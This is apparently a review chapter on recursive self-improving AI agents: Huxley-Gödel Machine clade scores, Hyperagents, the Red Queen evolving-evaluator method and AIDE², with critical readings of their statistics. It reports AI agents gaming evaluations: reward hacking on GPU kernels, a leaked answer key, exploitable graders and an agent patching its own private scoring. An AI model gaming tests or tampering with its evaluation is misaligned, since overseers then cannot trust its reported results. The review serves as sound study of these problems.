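A has the better score, but both of its children scored lower than it did. Both of B's children scored higher than B, so B looks like the better parent. Pooling the clade's results also bases the estimate on 30 attempts instead of 10.

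The estimate averages over the clade, while CMP depends on the agent the search finally selects. HGM narrows this gap by testing promising agents more, so they count for more in the average. If B's first child attempted 20 more tasks and passed 14, B's estimate would rise to 32/50, or 64 percent.

### Thompson sampling

Always expanding the clade with the highest estimate would neglect agents that have had few tests. HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of choosing between uncertain options. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the distribution

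Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

and expands the agent with the highest draw. This distribution covers the plausible success rates and becomes narrower as results accumulate. When τ is 1, an agent without any results can draw any rate from 0 to 1 with equal probability. In the example, B's draw would beat A's about 78 percent of the time. HGM raises τ as the budget runs out, so later draws stay closer to the estimates. Once half the budget is gone, τ is 2, and with the same results B would win about 86 percent of the time. B's two children would be competing in the same draw, since HGM can expand any agent in the tree.

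HGM also tests agents differently from DGM, which gives each new child a block of tests immediately. After every test, HGM decides whether to create another agent or test an existing one again. It chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling on each agent's own results, and it creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, while giving each agent 60 tests would allow only 13. At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, which puts agents with few tests at a disadvantage.

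### How well each measure predicts success

Wang and colleagues used the finished search trees to check which measure best predicted the highest score among an agent's descendants. They excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from HGM's estimate, so that the estimate didn't already include the outcome it was meant to predict. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more tests.

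| Measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM: own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM: clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly. The clade score predicted it better in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench was small without weighting. The comparison is also weakened because each method grew its own tree, so the rows describe different sets of agents, and agents in one tree are not independent because they share ancestors. Luck also inflates the highest score among several descendants, especially when some have attempted only a few tasks.

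### Results and CPU hours

Wang and colleagues gave each method 800 tests, the same starting agent and the same models. The scores below are for subsets of about 60 tasks. CPU hours are the processor time reserved for each run.

| Method | SWE-bench score | CPU hours | Polyglot score | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Run failed | 25.4% | 572 |
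| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads DGM by only two tasks on each benchmark, so these scores don't show that it finds better agents. Its time savings are clearer. It took 2.4 times less time on SWE-bench and 6.9 times less on Polyglot, at least partly because it runs tests and edits in parallel, which would help even without the clade measure.

A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related set, that do not appear in Verified. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the first agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. The gain on these unseen tasks was 5.3 points, about 1.7 times its likely standard error, compared with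 8.2 points on the tasks used for selection.

The paper's claim of "human-level" design rests on a comparison with the best verified entry on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. HGM's agent with GPT-5 solved 48.8 percent of the unseen tasks, and SWE-agent solved 48.3 percent. Because the two used different models, this result can't show which agent has the better design. In a fairer comparison, with both agents using GPT-5 mini, they scored about the same.

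### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
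- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, limited budget.
- The Gödel machine knows exactly how its final agent will be judged.

In this setting, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its child and discards the other. Every later agent descends from the one it keeps, so the value of keeping an agent is the expected quality of the final agent in its clade, which is its CMP. The best decision is therefore to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

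The theorem applies to the true CMP, which HGM only estimates by averaging past results. The theorem therefore supports looking at descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that HGM's choices are close to those of a Gödel machine.

### Later tests of both machines

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tested an adapted version of HGM's parent selection with twelve runs per setting and held-out tasks. It used two models on Polyglot and on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. The selected agents beat the first agent by 3.7 to 6.6 points on average. They also beat agents from a method that ranked parents by their own scores, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But that method used most of its budget on preliminary measurements and could test only 24 children in its main search, while the HGM version tested 144 or 176. The experiment therefore confirms that the gains are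 real but modest, and doesn't settle whether clade scores are a better guide than parents' own scores.

How far the improvements carry over seems to depend on the task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran HGM with a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The score rose from 50.8 to 77.9 percent on a Polyglot subset and from 68.3 to 73.3 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored slightly lower than the first agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and only 1.6 points higher on a multilingual set.

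Liu and colleagues also let the agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch, before it edits itself. With the same number of tests and edits, this version reached 93.2 percent on Polyglot and 78.3 percent on SWE-bench. The Polyglot agent also improved on both of the other sets, by 10.0 and 13.3 points. Each result comes from a single search, but the lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks out of 59. As with GEPA, giving the proposer better information may matter as much as the rule for choosing parents.

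In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) criticize HGM for testing agents on different random tasks, since an agent that gets easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar problem when running many tests in parallel. The easy ones finished first, so many new agents began with a string of successes before their success rates fell.

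Fu and colleagues test every agent on the same tasks and add a judge, a model that compares two agents' code and picks the more promising one. A search of at most 30 steps, starting from DGM's first agent, reached 35.1 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7 for DGM. Three repetitions scored between 32.0 and 35.6. The same method without the judge scored 29.8. Part of the lead over DGM may come from newer models, because GPT-5 mini wrote the edits and GPT-5.4 was the judge.

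Their results on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, show that the score from a search can be misleading. The first agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the highest-scoring agent solved 19. But over three tests on the full benchmark, the highest-scoring agent averaged 25 tasks and the first agent 26. The highest-scoring agent's main addition, a step for checking its own answers, was switched off by default. The judge had detected this from the code and preferred an agent that solved 18 tasks in the search. That agent later averaged 32.7 tasks on the full benchmark.

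## Hyperagents and the Red Queen method: changing the improver and the evaluator

In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself, because both tasks are coding. This does not hold when the agent's task is something else. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not teach it to find or repair faults in its own code.

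DGM's feature requests also came from a prompt that was written for software problems and that DGM could not edit. Another agent could improve that prompt, but then something would have to improve that agent, and so on. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the improver edit itself.

### One program that solves tasks and edits itself

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent attempts the tasks. The meta agent, or improver, edits the whole program, including its own code.

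In the minimal first version, the task agent sends the task to a language model in one call and returns the answer. The improver has a command line, a file editor, the results of earlier agents, the number of iterations left, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. In each iteration, the loop picks a parent from an archive much as DGM does, the parent's improver writes a child, and the loop tests the child on the tasks. An edit that makes the improver better can also improve later edits on that branch.

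In the main experiments, the hyperagent cannot change:

- the language models that both parts call
- the rule for choosing parents
- the tasks and the code that scores the answers
- the number of iterations.

An improver therefore cannot raise its score by rewriting the grader, but it could still exploit a weakness in the grader. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that an answer key leaked accidentally in both Hyperagents and the original DGM, though the leak alone does not show that the published scores are too high.

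### Held-out scores in three domains

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. For coding, they used the Polyglot exercises with the same models and number of iterations (80) as DGM. Hyperagents' score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, compared with 14.2 to 30.7 percent for DGM. The gains are similar, although Hyperagents had no instructions written specifically for coding. About a quarter of the exercises in the full benchmark were also used in the search.

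The other two domains shared one search of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the held-out test. Rewarding height alone makes the robot stand tall, so a high score requires a reward that teaches it to jump.

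The table gives held-out results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last row shows an existing AI reviewer and the simple reward for height.

| Version | Paper review, % correct | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 (0–51) | 0.000 (0.000–0.090) |
| DGM customized by hand | 59 (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 71 (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
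| Hyperagents, first improver writes every edit | 0 (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 (0–56) | 0.116 (0.000–0.348) |
| Existing solution | 63 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 71-point gain came from learning the right one. In one run, an agent that accepted 99 percent of papers was correct on about 49 percent of them, which suggests that an agent with the right format and no judgement would score around 50. By that measure, about 20 of the 71 points reflect better judgement.

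The format problem also affects the two ablations. When the first improver wrote every edit, the paper-review score usually stayed at zero, which suggests that this improver rarely fixed the format. Without an archive, each new agent replaced the last one even if it was worse, and the median paper-review score was also zero. Hyperagents beat both versions significantly in both domains. But the fixed improver had only a one-line instruction, so this doesn't show that self-editing beats a well-designed fixed improver.

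The hand-customized DGM, whose fixed prompt the researchers rewrote to suit the new domains, is a stronger test. Hyperagents had higher medians, but neither difference was statistically significant. A difference would also be hard to detect with five runs. If the researchers paired the runs, their statistical test could reach p < 0.05 only if it was one-sided and one method won all five pairs. The robots' behavior suggests a difference in kind, since Hyperagents almost always produced jumping, while the customized DGM often produced a robot that just stood tall.

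The edits to the task agent resemble edits people make. For paper review, an early version told the model to be "rigorous and critical", which did not work reliably. Later versions had it list weaknesses from a checklist and then apply explicit rules for accepting or rejecting. For the robot, a large improvement came from listing the variables the simulator provides, because the model had been inventing others.

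### imp@k and the transfer to mathematics grading

A good final agent does not prove that the improver got better, since a poor improver may get lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the improver separately. They freeze it, give it a starting task agent and let it produce up to k new ones. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent.

A separate validation set determines which new agent counts as the best. The measure gives every percentage point of gain equal weight, although going from 70 to 80 percent is usually harder than going from 0 to 10 percent.

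The new domain was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent has to match the grade of a human expert, choosing among 0, 1, 6 and 7 points. None of the transferred hyperagents had worked on this task before. From each earlier run on papers and robots, the researchers chose the agent with the highest growth score:

growth score = average over all descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) · 0.6^d,

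where d is the number of generations between them. A child that scores 10 points higher contributes 6 points to the average, and a great-grandchild that scores 10 points higher contributes about 2. Like HGM's clade measure, this judges an agent by its descendants, but it gives more credit for improvements that come soon.

With 50 attempts, the first improver had a median imp@50 of 0. So did improvers from the hand-customized DGM, even though they had done well in their own domains. Improvers from Hyperagents reached 63 points. The researchers transferred each part of the program separately to find out which was responsible for the higher score.

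| Part transferred | imp@50 in the five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 1, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0, 0, 10, 19, 56 | 10 |
| Improver only | 55, 57, 62, 63, 66 | 62 |
| Both | 54, 60, 63, 63, 63 | 63 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that improvement procedures can carry over to a new task, because nearly all the benefit came from the improver. The evolved improvers had gained tools useful in any domain. They recorded scores across generations, kept notes on what had worked and checked whether an agent was giving the same answer too often. One set of notes described an agent that had become too lenient, accepting 94 percent of papers, and included a plan for a stricter rule for borderline cases.

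The size of the gain should be read with the same caution as on paper review. The starting agents scored zero because of their output format, so an improver gained many points just by fixing the format. One evolved grader's instructions included an estimate that about 35 percent of solutions deserve full marks. If that is right, a grader that gave every solution full marks would already score about 35.

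The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When the improvers could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, transferred hyperagents reached 64 percent and new ones 61 percent, but the difference was not significant. Transfer gave a faster start, but the experiment does not show that it leads to a better final agent. In another run, a transferred improver started with an existing human-designed grader and raised its agreement with the experts from 56.1 to 60.1 percent on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search.

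### Limits on self-improvement

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The average held-out score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with the rule designed by people. None of these differences was significant, so it is unclear whether editing the rule helped. In every run, the agents reinvented a standard method that adds a bonus for options with few trials.

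A system that can edit its own improver will not necessarily do so. In an experiment in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), Hyperagents could edit its entire repository but kept no changes to its improver. In systems with explicit permission to change the improver, 20 to 45 percent of the changes they kept were to the improver.

Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and scoring were fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They also compared methods by iterations rather than computation, even though an evolved agent may make more model calls per iteration.

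### The Red Queen method

An improvement loop that relies on a fixed automatic test can't rank agents once they all pass everything in it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the evaluator changes along with the agents. The team is from the University of Cambridge, NVIDIA, the Cambridge spin-out Flower Labs and other institutions. The name refers to a 1973 biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do too, which is named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in the same place.

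The method builds on Hyperagents but chooses parents by HGM's clade scores. In the case of scientific papers, it works as follows.

1. Each program in the archive contains a writer, a reviewer and an improver that can edit all three. New reviewers therefore arise in the same way as new writers.
2. For a period called an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges the papers of every writer.
3. Meanwhile, the loop tests the reviewers in the archive on papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. These labelled examples, called the anchor, stay the same throughout.
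4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best result on the anchor takes over. A tie leaves the current one in place.
5. After a replacement, the loop deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the writers and their papers, and rescores old papers only when the search returns to them.

The anchor consists of solutions graded by human experts for proofs, and accepted and rejected program changes for code. The improver receives results only on separate training examples.

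Step 4 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong). A reviewer that gets 8 of 10 papers right has an estimate of 53 percent, while one that gets 80 of 100 right has an estimate of 73 percent. If every estimate is within η of the reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, then

accuracy of the new reviewer ≥ accuracy of the old reviewer − 2η.

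This limits the harm a bad replacement can do, but only on examples like those in the anchor. An evolving writer may produce papers with faults that no human-written example contains.

To address this, Iacob and colleagues add an adversarial pool of machine-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. Candidates for the next reviewer then receive the score

½ · accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ · accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ · share of the pool rejected.

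This rewards a reviewer for rejecting everything in the pool, even if some of the papers are good. In the experiment, a reviewer from the comparison method, which keeps its evaluator fixed, agreed with 88 percent of human decisions on 100 held-out papers but accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The reviewer selected with the pool accepted about 30 percent of each kind and agreed with 80 percent of the human decisions. Iacob and colleagues regard this as correcting a bias, but equal rates would be right only if the two kinds of paper were equally good, and no human reviewer judged the machine-written ones.

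### Why scores from different evaluators are hard to compare

Within an epoch, all writers face the same reviewer, so their scores are comparable. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 8 of 10 papers by one writer, and its stricter successor in the next epoch accepts 5 of 10 by another. The second writer may still be better, since the lower score may mean only that the reviewer was stricter. The method deletes old scores because adding them to new ones would favor writers that the lenient reviewer had judged.

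In an ablation with a fixed reviewer, the final writer had all 75 of its papers accepted, but the reviewer was right on only 78 percent of the anchor. With reviewer replacement and the adversarial pool, the writer's acceptance rate was 90 percent and the reviewer's accuracy was 95 percent, though with a wide margin of error. The perfect acceptance rate is weak evidence of the writer's quality because it came from the less accurate reviewer.

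The loop can rank reviewers and coding agents over a whole run because reviewers are judged against the anchor, which stays constant, and coding agents are judged by ordinary tests. Writers have no such standard, so after the search the researchers rescored the best writer from each epoch with a fixed panel of model reviewers.

### Results on held-out tasks

The comparison method uses the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. On the four tasks below, each method had only one search.

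| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% | 100 papers, four model reviewers |
| Average grade for proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three model graders |

The coding differences are two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, so both could be due to chance. The evolving code reviewer is also unlikely to explain the gain on DeepSWE. Every new reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer accepted only 21 percent of failing patches, but it also accepted just 35 percent of passing ones, and it took over long after the search had found its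 best coder.

The result for papers is stronger. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but the acceptance rate still rises from 26 to 42 percent when that reviewer is excluded. These figures measure what model reviewers accept, and they disagreed widely. For the same Red Queen writer, one reviewer accepted 2 percent of papers and another accepted 81 percent.

On proofs, the Red Queen method's lead over the fixed evaluator is well within the margin of error. It also took more search, finding its best prover after 88 million tokens, compared with 22 million for the fixed evaluator. A proof-writing system designed by people scored 4.07. When the researchers left out the grader that had evolved with the Red Queen prover, the two systems scored almost the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

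In another experiment, the method changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. The researchers repeated the robot test from Hyperagents but put increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path during the walking task. All five searches produced a robot that could jump in the held-out test, compared with three of five without obstacles. The average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. Making the training tasks harder may help, but a difference of two successes is weak evidence with only five searches per condition.

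### What the method saved

Validation took about two thirds of the tokens in these searches, while writing the edits took about a fifth in the runs with GPT-5.5. Iacob and colleagues therefore kept GPT-5.5 for the edits and had Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much cheaper open model, do the tasks during a search for paper reviewers. They report that this made finding a good reviewer about 13 times cheaper, with nearly the same held-out accuracy.

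Their own cost formula shows where the saving came from. Edits make up about 20 percent of the tokens and stay at full price, while the other 80 percent cost a tenth as much:

relative cost per token = 0.20 + 0.80 · 0.10 = 0.28.

Lower prices therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6. The rest of the saving came from this run finding its chosen reviewer after fewer tokens, which might not happen again. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, co-author Nic Lane calls it "a narrow result" that people should not overstate.

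The robot experiment also cost $24 to $27 per run, about a quarter of the original experiment's cost of about $104 in Hyperagents. It used more tokens, so the saving came from the cheaper model, not from a more efficient search.

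## AIDE²: improving a research agent on grades it cannot see

Unlike the Red Queen method, which replaces its evaluator during the search, AIDE² keeps its evaluator fixed and hides part of it from the agent being improved. The agent receives one set of scores while it works, and the loop uses another set to accept or reject it. The agent does machine-learning research by writing, running and revising code to raise a score, so testing one candidate means running a complete improvement loop inside the main one. The inner loop comes from an earlier agent called AIDE.

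### AIDE's tree of scripts

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is an agent for machine-learning competitions from the company Weco AI. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe it as a search through a tree of Python scripts. Each script trains a model and measures it on validation data. A language model writes new scripts with one of three operators:

- **Draft** writes a short plan and a new script from scratch.
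- **Debug** reads the error log of a broken script and repairs it without changing the approach.
- **Improve** makes exactly one change to a working script, such as a different optimizer, so that the effect of the change is measurable.

A fixed rule decides which operator comes next. As configured in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), AIDE first writes five drafts. It then chooses at random between repairing a broken script and improving the best working one, and stops after 30 scripts. It returns the script with the best validation score.

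OpenAI's MLE-bench tests such agents on 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle and measures how often they would have won a medal. With GPT-4o, AIDE earned a medal in 8.7 percent of attempts, while two other agents did so in 0.8 and 4.4 percent. With the stronger model o1-preview, AIDE's rate rose to 16.9 percent.

### Better operators helped more than better search

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing AIDE's search with a less greedy one made little difference when AIDE's operators were kept. AIDE mostly builds on its best script. The researchers tried two alternatives on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. One was an evolutionary search, and the other was Monte Carlo tree search, which spends some attempts on branches it has rarely tried.

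The team, based at Meta, then kept the greedy search and rewrote the operators. The new agent, AIRA, asks the model for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. When the model drafts or improves a script, AIRA shows it only the other attempts that started from the same point, which encourages variety. When the model repairs a script, AIRA shows it the whole chain of earlier repairs, so it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same fix.

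With DeepSeek R1, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 percent, and adding Monte Carlo tree search raised it to about 47 percent. The paper's summary gives the overall improvement as 39.6 to 47.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from the operators, although they also made the model write about twice as much text.

The software in which the agent ran had an even larger effect. AIDE with o1-preview had a published medal rate of 35.2 percent but reached 45.9 percent when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment. A score from another paper can therefore be a misleading baseline. Scores have also risen a great deal since 2025. *AREX-2* (Liu, 2026) reports 81.8 on MLE-bench Lite for an agent whose 27-billion-parameter model learned from records of long improvement runs.

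### Evaluation noise that looked like overfitting

Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation scores kept rising while its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. They estimated that choosing each final script by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. No real selection rule could gain that much, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck.

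In AIDE and AIRA, each script splits the training data in its own way and reports its own score. A script can come out on top because its validation examples were easy or because its scoring code has a bug. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, moved the scoring out of the agent's hands. They divided the labelled data once and used the same division for every script:

- 80 percent for training
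- 10 percent for the search score, which guides the search
- 10 percent for the final selection score, which only chooses the answer at the end.

A separate program computes both scores. The agent sees the search score but not the labels used to compute it, and it never sees the final selection score.

On 30 Kaggle competitions, this agent ranked, on average, above 71.8 percent of the human entries after 24 hours and 76.0 percent after 72 hours. With self-reported scores, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3 percent, so the extra two days did not improve its rank.

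Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agent was overfitting the search examples. If it was, test results should have worsened over the run when the answer was chosen by search score. They kept improving instead, and choosing by the separate final score was only marginally better. The earlier decline therefore came mostly from inconsistent measurement. When every script is scored on the same examples, an easy split raises all the scores together and does not favour any one candidate, as in the formula for the winner's curse.

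The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effects of lucky splits from those of bugs in the scripts' scoring code. It also doesn't show that a fixed selection set is always safe. Hu and Tang's prompt loops used fixed sets too, and the smallest ones, with 16 tasks, gave badly inflated scores. A tenth of a Kaggle dataset usually contains far more than 16 examples, which probably explains much of the difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing time.

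### Public scores, private grades and a fixed budget

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies AIDE's method to AIDE itself. In the resulting system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites an inner one. The inner agent starts as a simplified version of AIDE without the parts specific to machine learning. Each step of the outer loop works as follows.

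1. The outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the incumbent.
2. The rewritten agent attempts a fixed set of tasks. On each one it repeatedly edits a program and sees a public score, until it has spent the task's budget.
3. The agent returns one program of its own choice for each task.
4. The loop scores these programs on private data that the inner agent never sees, and averages the results into a grade.
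5. The rewritten agent becomes the incumbent if its grade is the highest so far.

If agent a returns the program x_t for task t, and r_t is the private score on that task, then its grade over T tasks is

g(a) = (1/T) · [r_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2) + … + r_T(x_T)].

The loop runs each task several times and averages the scores, because the same agent can find different programs in different runs.

Suppose an agent has found two programs for a task. The first has a public score of 0.80 and a private score of 0.78, and the second has a public score of 0.84 and a private score of 0.75. An agent that always returns the program with the highest public score gets 0.75, while one that recognizes the second program as fragile and returns the first gets 0.78. Because the outer loop uses the private scores, it favours agents that can judge which results will hold up.

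Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. The agent therefore cannot raise its grade by spending more, as the best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could. But if a rewrite halves the cost of each step, the agent can take twice as many steps for the same money. Srikanth and colleagues describe an agent as more efficient at research if it earns a higher grade at the same cost.

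The tasks came from three families: training machine-learning models, writing programs for hard combinatorial problems, and improving other agents' harnesses. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, since rewriting the inner agent costs much less than testing the new version.

The private scores are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent sees them, and the loop uses them to choose among all its candidates, so they are not held-out scores.

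According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. But the Darwin Gödel Machine had let coding agents rewrite themselves the year before, and AIDE²'s main run kept the same outer agent throughout, without replacing it with any of the improved agents. Weco's staff had developed that outer agent, itself a research agent, over two years.

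### Eight days and 99 rewrites

The main run lasted eight days and tested 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs also improved the agent more than once, accepting two and four rewrites.

The private scores affected which rewrites were accepted. In the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores. A loop that used only public scores could have accepted them.

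Some of the rejected ideas resemble methods from other improvement loops. Islands like those in AlphaEvolve's archive lowered the grade by 0.021. Having a model judge programs in pairs lowered it by 0.090. A rule that used the results of a program's descendants scored 0.004 below the incumbent, which is within the noise. Each result depends on one implementation at one point in the run, so these results are weak evidence against the methods.

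AIDE² accepts any rewrite that raises the grade, however slightly. The seven accepted rewrites raised it by an average of 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with ordinary variation between runs. Some rewrites may therefore have been accepted by luck, and lock-in could then have prevented better successors from being accepted.

The final agent's lead over the human-built one on these tasks also comes partly from selection, because 0.778 is the highest of many grades.

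### Results on four other benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests. For MLE-bench, they used the 22 competitions of the Lite version and scored agents by average rank, not medals. FML-Bench has 18 tasks in realistic research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agent edits the core of a physics-based weather model, and the score is the improvement in the model's forecasts. The table gives average scores with one standard error.

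| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

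The final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors on ALE-Bench, MLE-bench and FML-Bench. This is good evidence that the loop found real improvements and did not just overfit to its own tasks.

The comparison with the human-built agent is less decisive. On MLE-bench and FML-Bench, the final agent and the human-built agent scored too close to separate. The final agent won clearly on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was an easy baseline to beat there. It scored no higher than the starting agent, so two years of human work had apparently produced no gain on this kind of problem.

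The weather task was unlike anything in the selection set. In all three repetitions, both improved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This result, from a single task, suggests the improved agents search more reliably. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved.

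The gains carried over to other models when each run had a budget of $20. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final agent's code scored 1858, compared with 1796 for the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the starting agent's code, a difference of just under two standard errors. The gains on MLE-bench were smaller, and with Fable 5 the gain was within one standard error.

### What the final agent did differently

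The starting agent always edited its best program, so nearly all its attempts could descend from one draft. The final agent labels each draft with one of five strategies, including a cautious approach, an aggressive rewrite and an ensemble of several models. In 70 percent of steps, it chooses a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule that favours options with good results or few trials. In the rest, it draws a strategy at random, with better odds for those whose best programs score higher. It then edits the best program with that label.

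Every five steps, the agent also takes its best program overall and develops it under a different strategy. This gives a stalled search a new direction without discarding its progress.

A second group of changes made the prompts shorter. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent includes only a summary of the original program and some recent attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed dollar budget covers more attempts. If at least 15 percent of its programs fail, the agent also includes up to three common error messages to help the model avoid repeating them.

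In every coding prompt, the final agent also reminds the model that private data will decide the score and asks for solutions that will generalize. Another new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a program because of one lucky score. Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the held-out runs and found that it never changed the agent's choice. They acknowledge that it is unclear which parts of the evolved code matter and which are left over from earlier steps.

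One rewrite repaired the evaluation. On one selection task, the private scoring script gave no credit for any test case if one failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher, which is another reason to rely on the outside benchmarks. It also means an inner agent could affect how the private tests ran even though it could not see their results.

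### Less reward hacking on GPU kernels

A loop that selects for high scores could produce agents that are better at cheating. Srikanth and colleagues looked for this in writing GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used. The agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernel into the training code of a real model and measured the speedup there.

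A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 percent faster in isolation but then crashed in the real model or kept less than half of its speedup there. Over 38 combinations of a kernel and a model, the rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for both the agent from step 47 and the human-built agent, and 32 percent for the final agent. Weco's July figures, reported in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), showed a fall from 63 to 34 percent, rather than the 55 to 32 percent in the September paper.

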